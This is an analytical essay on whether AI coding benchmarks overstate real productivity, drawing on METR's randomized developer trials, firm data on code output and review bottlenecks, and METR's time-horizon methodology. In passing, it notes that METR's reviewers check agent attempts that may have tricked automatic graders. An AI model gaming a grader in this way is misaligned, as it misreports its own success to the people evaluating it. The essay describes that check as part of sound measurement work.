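| Microsoft, Accenture and a third company | Ordinary work for an employer | Tasks completed | 26% more |
| METR, early 2025 | Real tasks in projects the developers knew well | Time on tasks listed in advance | 19% more |

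The trials differ in too many ways for any single difference to explain the results. Developers' familiarity with the work probably matters. METR's developers slowed down more on the issues they knew best, and the senior developers in the company trial, who also knew their code, gained little.

The choice of outcome could matter just as much. In METR's trial, developers produced 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. Since they took about 19% longer, they wrote very roughly 24% more lines per hour of actual work (1.47/1.19 = 1.24). An experiment that measured lines of code per hour could therefore have reported a gain of about 24% from the same tasks. Some of the extra code may have been useful, as developers gave mixed reports on whether AI led them to do more than the task required.

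### Feeling faster

Before they started, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%.

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they were wrong about whether AI would shorten the tasks, even after dozens of hours of using it.

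In the screen recordings, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing AI output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could make a task feel shorter, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

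The researchers examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and judged five likely: overoptimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, unreliable AI output, and AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about the code. They found evidence against six others, including cheating and unfamiliar software, and could not decide about the remaining ten. They present these findings as only suggestive because they had little data in each subgroup.

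The developers believed AI had sped them up when it had not, so users' reports of saved time are not a reliable check on high benchmark scores. More recently, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who put the median change in the value of their work due to AI at 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of that figure. The tools had improved a great deal by then, so the workers may be right that AI made their work more valuable, but their estimates are weak evidence of how much.

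### How a slowdown fits with high benchmark scores

In mid-2025 the leading models solved about 70–75% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. When METR published its trial, it offered three ways to reconcile the slowdown with such scores. The trial may underestimate AI's capabilities, benchmarks and users' reports may overestimate them, or all the methods may be sound but cover different kinds of work.

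The trial may underestimate AI. Developers used the models in a fairly basic way, without generating many attempts and choosing the best, and a better setup might have made the output more reliable. In an essay on a randomized trial in biology, METR (2026) lists this possibility among the reasons a trial and a benchmark may disagree. But most of the faults in method that Becker and colleagues looked for did not seem to explain the slowdown. For example, developers who already knew Cursor slowed down by a similar amount, and other ways of estimating the effect gave similar results.

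The evidence that benchmarks overestimate AI comes mainly from the patches described in the previous section, which passed the tests but were not fit to merge. METR suggested this helps explain how Claude 3.7 Sonnet could succeed on about half of hour-long benchmark tasks while AI tools slowed developers down on tasks of similar length.

A little algebra shows how that could happen. Suppose a task takes *t* minutes by hand. A developer first tries AI, spending *r* minutes on prompting, waiting and checking. With probability *p* the attempt is worth keeping and takes *f* minutes to repair; otherwise the developer starts again by hand. The average time is

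$$r + pf + (1-p)t$$

which is less than *t* only if *r* < *p*(*t* − *f*). METR's study of those patches gives rough values: *t* was 78 minutes, *p* was 38% if we count every attempt that passed the tests, and *f* was 26 minutes. The limit on *r* is then about 20 minutes. A developer who spent half an hour per task on prompting and checking would take 88 minutes on average, 13% longer than without AI.

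The model can slow developers down even though it gets more than a third of the tasks basically right. A benchmark would count each of those as a success and subtract nothing for the failures. In practice, developers can often rescue part of a failed attempt, which makes AI more worthwhile than the formula suggests. They can also learn which tasks not to give it. The calculation shows only that a slowdown is compatible with a respectable score, and why uplift could rise quickly once a model becomes reliable. If *p* were 80% and the other figures stayed the same, the limit on *r* would be 42 minutes.

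METR's remaining explanation is that benchmarks and the trial cover different kinds of work. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer, Becker said that benchmarks such as SWE-bench often use contained environments that need little coordination between people, whereas large projects and interaction with the outside world are more complicated. This is close to the claim that benchmarks are selected for tractability. The trial supports that claim to some extent, since self-contained tasks mostly lack two of the five likely causes of the slowdown, large complex projects and unwritten knowledge.

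However, the trial also selected developers who already knew their projects well. An expert with five years' experience of a project is hard to speed up, so the same model could slow that expert down and help a newcomer to the same code. Becker and colleagues say that their results are consistent with large speedups in small new projects or unfamiliar code. A benchmark measures AI alone, while a trial compares people using AI with similar people working without it. The slowdown is therefore good evidence against using benchmark scores to forecast time saved, but weaker evidence that the scores overstate what the model can do by itself.

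### The second trial and the meaning of −18%

All of this describes tools from the first half of 2025. That August, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR kept the basic design but cut the pay to $50 an hour.

METR (2026) reported these estimates:

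| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign here means less time. For the returning developers, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 82 with it. METR calls this "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown, especially since the earlier estimate was a 19% slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the estimate for these developers as "essentially unchanged", apparently mistaking −18% for another slowdown, when the estimate had changed from a slowdown to a speedup.

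Neither group's result is distinguishable from zero on its own, since both intervals include it. Dividing 0.82 by 1.19 gives 0.69, so time with AI relative to time without it fell by about 31% between the trials. If the two estimates were independent, the interval around that figure would run from roughly 5% to 50%. They are not fully independent, because some of the same people took part in both trials. The six who did not return may also have differed from the ten who did. Still, the result is consistent with the rapid progress measured on benchmarks during 2025. Benchmarks could have greatly overstated how useful models were in early 2025 and still have correctly shown that models were improving quickly.

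The new developers gained less from AI than the returning group, even though their projects included smaller and less mature ones, on which the first trial would lead us to expect more help from AI. The intervals are so wide that this difference could easily be chance.

### The tasks that developers kept back

METR regards even these figures as unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. By late 2025 many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. Among those who did take part, 30–50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another, asked to return, said "I really like using AI!" and was torn between helping and keeping the tools.

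An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks developers submit and 50% on the tasks they keep back, which make up a fifth of their work. The saving on all their work is then 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 13%, which is about three times what the trial would report. Nobody knows the real share of tasks kept back. METR's 30–50% is the proportion of developers who kept back at least one task, not the proportion of tasks kept back.

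A field trial is therefore subject to selection like a benchmark, but probably in the opposite direction. Benchmark builders leave out tasks that are awkward to grade, which may be the ones on which AI does worst, whereas developers in the trial left out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the benefit, and that AI tools probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, though it calls its data only very weak evidence about the size of the increase.

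The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The developer also submitted mostly neat, well-defined tasks, because large open-ended new projects were harder to describe, "even though AI speed up might have been larger". These choices favored tractable tasks, and the developer thought they excluded work on which AI was especially helpful. This is one person's impression, and the trial had shown how unreliable such impressions can be, but it suggests that AI does not always help least with awkward tasks.

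METR released the data from the second trial, so the remaining tasks can be checked for signs of the missing speedups. In a regression across the whole sample, AI saved an estimated 6% of developers' time. The saving was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The developer who benefited most saved an estimated 25%. So developers could perhaps predict somewhat which tasks AI would speed up, even though they were far too optimistic about the average.

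These differences are tentative. The one-hour threshold was chosen after trying different cutoffs to find a larger effect, and the analysis does not estimate how much of the difference is due to chance. If half of all the work is missing from the sample, and that half resembles the most favorable cases in the data, the overall saving rises to about 20%. But no such adjustment can recover tasks that were never in the sample. The true saving could be much higher if the missing tasks include jobs that AI reduces from 20 hours to two.

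The way developers now used AI caused other problems. Some started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, and could not say how long either had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Some said the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they had AI.

AI also changed which tasks were worth doing. METR's note *Task Substitution and Uplift* distinguishes uplift on old tasks, on new tasks, and in value. Suppose a developer usually fixes bugs, which AI doesn't help her do faster. With AI, she instead spends an hour building a dashboard that would have taken her ten hours by hand. Her uplift is 1 (no change) on the old task and 10 on the new one. If the dashboard is worth as much to her company as two hours of bug fixing, her uplift in value is 2. A trial that has developers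 choose their tasks in advance can measure something between the first two numbers, while an employer would care about the third.

### A fixed task and two models

METR considered several possible solutions. It could pay developers more for shorter, more intensive experiments. It could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop them from holding back particular tasks. But that would make it even harder to recruit developers who like AI, and the study would need more developers to detect an effect. METR could also go back to setting everyone the same task.

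METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a research note by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud published on November 30, reports a pilot of this last approach, with the important change that every participant had AI and was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing AI model) run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times (8/4.4).

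The design avoids the worst problems of the second trial. Developers don't choose the task, so they can't hold back their favorites. No one has to work without AI, so enthusiasts have less reason to decline to take part. The comparison also bears directly on the trend, because it measures what people gained from a newer model on the same task.

The pilot had no group working without AI, so it shows how the two models compare but not how much either one helped. It also covers only one task, which closely resembles a benchmark task because METR set it in advance and the result can be measured by timing a script. This prevents developers from selecting the tasks, but it brings back selection by the researchers. A speedup of 1.8 on such a task may not carry over to work in a ten-year-old project with demanding maintainers.

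The figure of 1.8 compares hours of human work, not the speed of the finished scripts. Suppose one group cut a script's running time from 60 minutes to 22 in four hours, then spent another four getting it down to 20. A second group that reached 20 minutes after 4.4 hours would count as 1.8 times as fast, although its script would run only about two minutes faster than the first group's at that point. The clock also counted only active human time, so hours in which an agent worked alone presumably were not counted.

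More tasks would help with some of this. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a LessWrong post, proposes giving people the latest AI and about 50 tasks, each with an estimate of how long it would take without AI. Assuming an average of an hour per task, it estimates a cost of about $10,000 for each new model, and perhaps ten times that in fields with expensive experts. Ideally, the tasks would be easy to check, but they would not have to be. An AI company could afford this, but the result would depend heavily on the estimates of how long the tasks take without AI, which nobody would test by experiment.

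A natural experiment suggests that a better model may make less difference in ordinary work than it did in METR's pilot. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and developers who had been using it went back to older models, mostly Claude Opus 4.8. Their merge rates barely changed, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard. Five upgrades to newer models in 2026 also brought no reliable increase, but starting to use a coding agent had a much larger effect.

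The two findings do not directly conflict. The developers went back to Opus 4.8, which is newer than the Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot, so they lost less than the pilot's comparison would suggest. The shutdown was also not a randomized experiment, and a count of merged changes has the same weakness here as in the early company trials, since it does not show whether the changes became larger or better. The count also depends on how quickly other people review the code, and a better model does not necessarily speed up their reviews.

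## Company output, adoption and revenue

Company records avoid the problem of tasks chosen for tractability, because benchmark builders don't decide what a company releases or what its customers pay for. But these records also reflect many things besides AI's ability, such as hiring and sales.

### More code, but few more finished jobs

Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) uses data from Jellyfish, whose software helps companies track their engineers' work. The data cover 718 firms and about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes on GitHub, calendar meetings, and entries in Jira, a task-tracking program.

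The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared the change in output at firms that had adopted them with the change at firms that adopted later or never. If output rose 10% among adopters and 7% among the others, for example, they would attribute 3 percentage points to AI. This works only if output in both groups would have changed by similar amounts without AI. They argue that it would have, because the timing of adoption depended heavily on how long each firm's legal approval, security checks and pilots took. The assumption would fail for a firm that bought AI tools because it was about to start a big project.

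Assistants that suggest code had small effects, and only a 9% rise in commits (saved changes to the code) was statistically significant. Agents had larger effects, with lines of code rising 30%, commits 20% and pull requests 23% after firms adopted them.

The amount of finished work hardly changed. Chen and Stratton counted Jira issues, which teams close once the code is in use, and "epics", which are whole features or projects. Both counts rose slightly, but the increases could easily be due to chance. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. A shift toward bigger jobs could have hidden a gain, so they used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time. They also found no measurable effect on employment.

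Meanwhile, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become a bottleneck that kept much of the extra code from becoming extra output.

### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI unnoticed. The table shows how much each measure of output rose 21–30 weeks after adoption. The combined figures are rounded.

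| Tools | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Agents working alongside the developer | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| All tools, including agents working alone | 1,630% | 180% | 150% | 50% | 30% |

People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose 23% after people adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine. Even if busy periods caused all of that rise, most of the 109% rise for agents would remain.

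The figure for releases is less reliable. It covers only developers who had already been releasing software, and a developer can put more into each release without releasing more often. The effect was also still growing during the study, as one would expect if software takes months to finish.

The researchers also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. This lack of growth in use is poor evidence about what AI can do, because people have limited time for apps, however well made they are.

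### Why instant coding would not double output

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on managing AI-assisted development, estimates that writing and testing code takes up 25–35% of software development. The rest goes to review, working out requirements, debugging, meetings and documentation. If coding is a share *c* of the work and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

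$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/s}$$

If a ten-hour job includes three hours of coding, *c* is 30%. If coding takes half as long, the job takes 8.5 hours and the speedup is 1.18. If coding becomes instant, seven hours of other work remain and the speedup is 10/7, or 1.43. A model that helped only with coding could therefore earn a perfect score on every coding benchmark and still raise a company's output by no more than 43%.

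Benchmark scores can therefore be accurate even if output rises only slightly. They would mislead only someone who assumed that software development consists entirely of coding, which is the objection that benchmarks cover too narrow a range of work.

This arithmetic does not fully explain what Chen and Stratton found. In the ten-hour example, faster coding raises the amount of code and the number of finished jobs by the same percentage. In their data, code rose about 30% and finished jobs at most 12%, so the code per finished job grew by at least about 16% (1.30/1.12). The extra code may have been bulkier, waiting for review, or part of work that nobody had listed in Jira. Some of it may have been discarded.

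AI can also make the other steps slower. Suppose two of the seven remaining hours are review. If coding becomes instant but review now takes four hours, the job takes nine hours and the speedup is only 1.11. If review takes five hours, the job takes ten hours, the same as without AI.

### Poor code or slow review

More code may have led to so little extra output because AI writes worse code than its benchmark scores suggest, or because the code is fine but has to wait for people. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, a September 2026 report on the study by Demirer and colleagues, attributes the small gain to "human bottlenecks".

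The study itself supports that less directly. Demirer and colleagues assume that each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and they estimate how easily one can replace the other. Their best fit is an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. The higher the number, the more easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. They fitted this number to the autocomplete results alone and describe the model as highly stylized. The gains would also shrink from stage to stage in much the same way if much of the AI code were worthless, and the researchers acknowledge that they could measure quality only indirectly.

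The review data are more helpful, although longer review times fit both explanations, since reviewers may have more code to check or may find each piece harder to check. Requests for revision point more toward poor code, because reviewers usually ask for changes when something is wrong. Comments also point that way, but less clearly, because larger changes attract more comments whatever their quality and AI reviewers leave comments too.

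*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) examines open-source projects after the introduction of GitHub Copilot. The projects produced more code and less active contributors did more, but experienced developers had more review and rework to do. Some of that rework may be due to the change in who was submitting code, rather than to the quality of the AI's suggestions.

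The two explanations also overlap. Companies have people review AI code partly because they can't yet trust it, and much of the review bottleneck would disappear if the code were reliable enough to merge unread. Slow review, unlike, for example, the time a team spends deciding what to build, is therefore partly a sign of a weakness in AI that benchmarks graded by tests don't measure.

### A company that let AI do the reviewing

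One company eased the bottleneck. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a rise of about 46% to AI, based on developers' output before and after they started using it and adjusted for company-wide trends.

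The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than pull requests overall.

Total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also wrote comments less often. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, though one would expect it to rise if the AI code had been bad. Pull requests labeled as AI-written were also merged at the same rate as others.

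This favors the bottleneck explanation, since output rose a lot when people checked less of it. But a growing number of pull requests can keep the proportion of reversals low, and reversals would not reveal code that is merely hard to maintain, which was a frequent complaint of METR's maintainers. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but the estimate for older ones was 12% and could easily be due to chance. Nobody measured whether customers got twice as much useful software.

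AI code review may not help everywhere. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company, found that those who used AI for reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests than those who didn't. The people with the most reviews to do may have been the most likely to use AI, which would hide some of the benefit.

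Field data partly match the trend in benchmarks. Demirer et al. found that Claude Code's effect on commits among its earliest users leveled off while Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. They attribute the rise to better models rather than practice. In another study, He et al. could not separate the effects of better models and practice. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases.

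### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that by May Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged.

Kwa (2026), in a July note on METR's website, tried to work out how much more research this implies. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as before, that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI gives no help with the other half, and that people divide their time so as to get the most research done. He then used a standard economic formula, Cobb-Douglas, in which the quantities of code and other work are each raised to a power and multiplied together. If code output rises by a factor *M*, and *β* is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding, the uplift is

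$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

The earlier formula gives a maximum uplift of 2 for a job that is half coding. Kwa's result is higher because his formula lets researchers rely more on code when it becomes easier to produce, for instance by running an extra experiment instead of thinking for another day. If they needed code and other work in fixed proportions, they would have no use for more than twice as much code. Kwa argues that an eightfold rise in code therefore rules out a strict bottleneck. When he varied how easily code and other work can replace each other, the uplift stayed between about 2.75 and 2.91. When he assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, it fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

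All of this depends on the new lines of code being worth as much as the old ones. If the elasticity of 0.25 from the GitHub study applied at Anthropic, Kwa's equations would imply that AI had made coding about 270 times as fast, which is hard to believe. The two studies define the inputs differently, so the elasticity may not apply. Another possible explanation is that much of Anthropic's new code is worth less than code used to be.

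In METR's first trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. When Kwa corrects for this, his uplift estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. He adds that researchers may also write barely useful code because it now takes little effort or because working with AI is fun. If AI needed twice as many lines for the same functionality and half of the remaining code were worthless, the true increase in code would be twofold and the uplift only 1.41.

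Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had earlier guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because so much of the code would have little value. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa. He replies that AI was already writing most of the code when code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level, so wordier code can't explain most of that growth. His central guess is an uplift of about 2.5.

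In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic staff gave a median estimate of a fourfold increase in their output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what that means, since taken literally the company would gain as much as if every technical employee worked four hours for each hour they work now. People who know the research on self-reports seem to be more cautious. In the survey of technical workers described in the previous section, METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other subgroup.

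Anthropic also said in April that AI had come nowhere near doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa thinks this is compatible with his estimate, because AI research needs computing power as well as people. By one rule of thumb, a 2.83-fold uplift for researchers would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.77. Computing power would then limit the company's research, just as review limits software releases.

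### Revenue has outrun most forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that AI revenue had exceeded forecasts. If benchmarks made AI look much more useful than it is, we might expect disappointed customers and revenue below forecasts. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the end of the year may turn out too high.

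Forecasters underestimated both revenue and mathematics scores, which is some evidence against the claim that benchmarks greatly overstate progress.

Revenue is limited evidence of progress, because customers pay for a model's attempts whether or not they succeed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Some of that money replaced spending on another tool, Cursor. Still, someone who judged AI's usefulness there by spending on Claude Code would have seen a twentyfold improvement. Revenue also grows when more customers buy the same model, even if the model gets no better.

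Epoch AI checked predictions of benchmark scores for 2025 and found that the median forecasts were mostly close, with one cybersecurity test as the main exception. Revenue was ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, but *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that overall progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised that estimate to about 75%.

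### Adoption and profits

AI adoption varies widely between fields. He et al. cite a 2026 figure of over 70% of software developers using AI daily. Todd reports that AI assisted with only 5.7% of tasks across all work at the end of 2025, which was more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. But Todd adds that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

Firms take time to approve new software, train people and reorganize work around it, so slow adoption alone doesn't show that AI can't do much of what companies need. Chen and Stratton's method depends on delays in buying AI tools, which they assume have little to do with how a firm is doing. A count of AI-assisted tasks also misses improvement within a task, because each task counts once whether the model corrects a few words or does most of the work.

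Company profits would be an even weaker guide to AI ability. If all firms in an industry become more efficient, competition may lead them to pass the savings on to customers. A firm may also spend as much on AI as it saves. Weak AI would leave profits flat too, so flat profits alone don't show which explanation is right.

Adoption is an equally unreliable sign that AI works well, since some employers now require it. He and colleagues note that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Even strong pressure from management may take a long time to work. The company they studied gave its engineers unlimited access to AI tools and set a public target, and it took ten months to double its pull requests.

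## METR's time-horizon tests: clean tasks, messy tasks and judgment

METR's time-horizon tests measure what AI can do without the reviewers, managers and customers who also affect a company's output. An agent works alone on tasks that METR has also given to people, and METR expresses the result in hours of human work. A horizon of two hours is easier to picture than a score of 62%, which is probably one reason so many forecasts start from METR's chart. The horizon is also easy to misread, because readers may take "two hours" to mean any two hours of office work.

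### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first times people on its tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4). For tasks without reliable times, METR uses expert estimates or the times of people who were testing the task.

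The agent then attempts each task six times. Automatic graders mark the attempts, and human reviewers check any in which the agent may have tricked the grader. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success *P* from the logarithm of the human time *t*:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the difference in the brackets is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, lengthening a task from one minute to two reduces the odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from four hours to eight.

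A hypothetical model with a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 0.6 would have a predicted success rate of 65% on one-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model's predicted success rate is 80%. For this model, it would be about 24 minutes.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

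The estimates are also imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original work, wrote in his January note for METR that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He thinks it is pointless to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

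### What METR concedes about its tasks

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. The tasks are therefore selected for tractability in much the same way as those in other benchmarks, and METR calls them much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and have goals that a program can't score.

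The tasks also require little background knowledge. METR chose such tasks to make the comparison fair, since neither the agent nor the person has seen the code before. The human times are therefore those of a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the project might finish the same task much sooner, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

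None of the tasks in the suite Kwa described involved repeated exchanges with a person, although most human projects that last months require collaboration. This makes very long horizons hard to interpret. A three-year horizon could mean an AI can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who gets none, and Kwa says there is no right answer.

Even on clean tasks, a 50% success rate is often too low for an employer to hand the work to AI. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when errors are costly and hard to spot. Doubling the time horizon also does not double the amount of automation, because although a better model may need help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

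### The messiness test

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, METR tried to measure how much the cleanness of its tasks matters. The researchers listed 16 features that make real work "messy" and scored each task by how many it had. The features included limited resources, irreversible mistakes, an environment that changes while the agent works, and a need to seek out missing information.

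Agents succeeded less often on messier tasks than the length of the tasks alone would predict. When the researchers split the suite into messier and cleaner halves, success rates were lower on the messier half but had risen at a similar rate on both. The suite's cleanness therefore appeared to overstate AI ability but not how fast it was improving.

Even the messier half of the tasks was not very messy. The average task scored about 3 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas the researchers thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If progress slows only on very messy work, this comparison would not have shown it.

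An obvious criticism is that METR should have made the messier half its headline result, because those tasks are closer to ordinary work and people who see only the chart will think AI is more capable than it is. Kwa makes the main reply in his note, that the horizon of any particular model was never the important number. He cares more about the slope of the long-run trend and when it reaches tasks that take a month.

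A little algebra shows how much the choice would matter. Suppose horizons on messy tasks are shorter by a factor of *k*, and both horizons double every *D* months. Messy tasks then lag behind clean ones by

$$\text{lag} = D \log_2 k$$

If *k* is 8 and *D* is 7 months, the lag is 21 months. A manager who wants to give AI a messy eight-hour task today would be badly misled, since AI can manage only a one-hour messy task. But a forecast of when AI will be able to do a month of work would be off by only those 21 months.

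The criticism is therefore right about the level, and METR could have prevented some confusion by giving the lower figure equal prominence. Kwa's reply works for the trend as long as the two horizons grow at the same rate, which the 2025 data support only for mildly messy tasks.

### Horizons in other fields

The original tasks were mostly about software and research. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), researchers applied the same approach to other benchmarks, with these results:

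| Field | Time horizon in mid-2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, math contests and programming | 50 to over 200 minutes | Doubling every 2–6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not comparable | About 0.6 doublings a year |
| Questions about videos | Over 50% correct on videos of about an hour | Time horizon may not be a suitable measure |

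In visual computer use, an agent works a computer by looking at the screen, as a person would. Its time horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter than in programming, which amounts to a lag of 21 to 27 months if horizons double every four months. By this measure, an agent that clicked through web pages in mid-2025 was about as good as a programming agent would have been two years earlier.

Models did far worse on the computer-use benchmarks than on programming, even though programs grade both. This is some evidence against the idea that AI is good at whatever a program can grade. Kwa attributes the difference partly to poor perception. Developers may find it easier to train a model on tasks that are easy to grade, but the model can still lack another ability the task requires.

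Self-driving improved most slowly, with its time horizon doubling about every 20 months. It is also the field in the comparison that depends most on events outside a computer. But cars use different AI systems from chatbots and have much stricter safety requirements, so slow progress in self-driving is weak evidence about how fast language models will improve at, for example, office work. Physical tasks can be hard for language models too. Kwa puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

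METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some fields, the time a task takes a human may not be a useful measure of its difficulty. In SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark made from paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job should roughly reflect how long it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

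### Checks on the trend

METR's case depends on the trend, so errors that change the slope are more serious than errors in any one horizon. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. The doubling time over the whole period barely changed, from 195.8 days to 196.5. But for models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131, so recent progress looked faster on the suite with more long tasks.

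ErnestScribbler (2026) examined METR's data on human completion times in a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR treats the length of each task as known exactly, even if only one or two people completed it. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%. METR also ignores failed human attempts. Including them raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that many people fail probably takes longer than the successful attempts did. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

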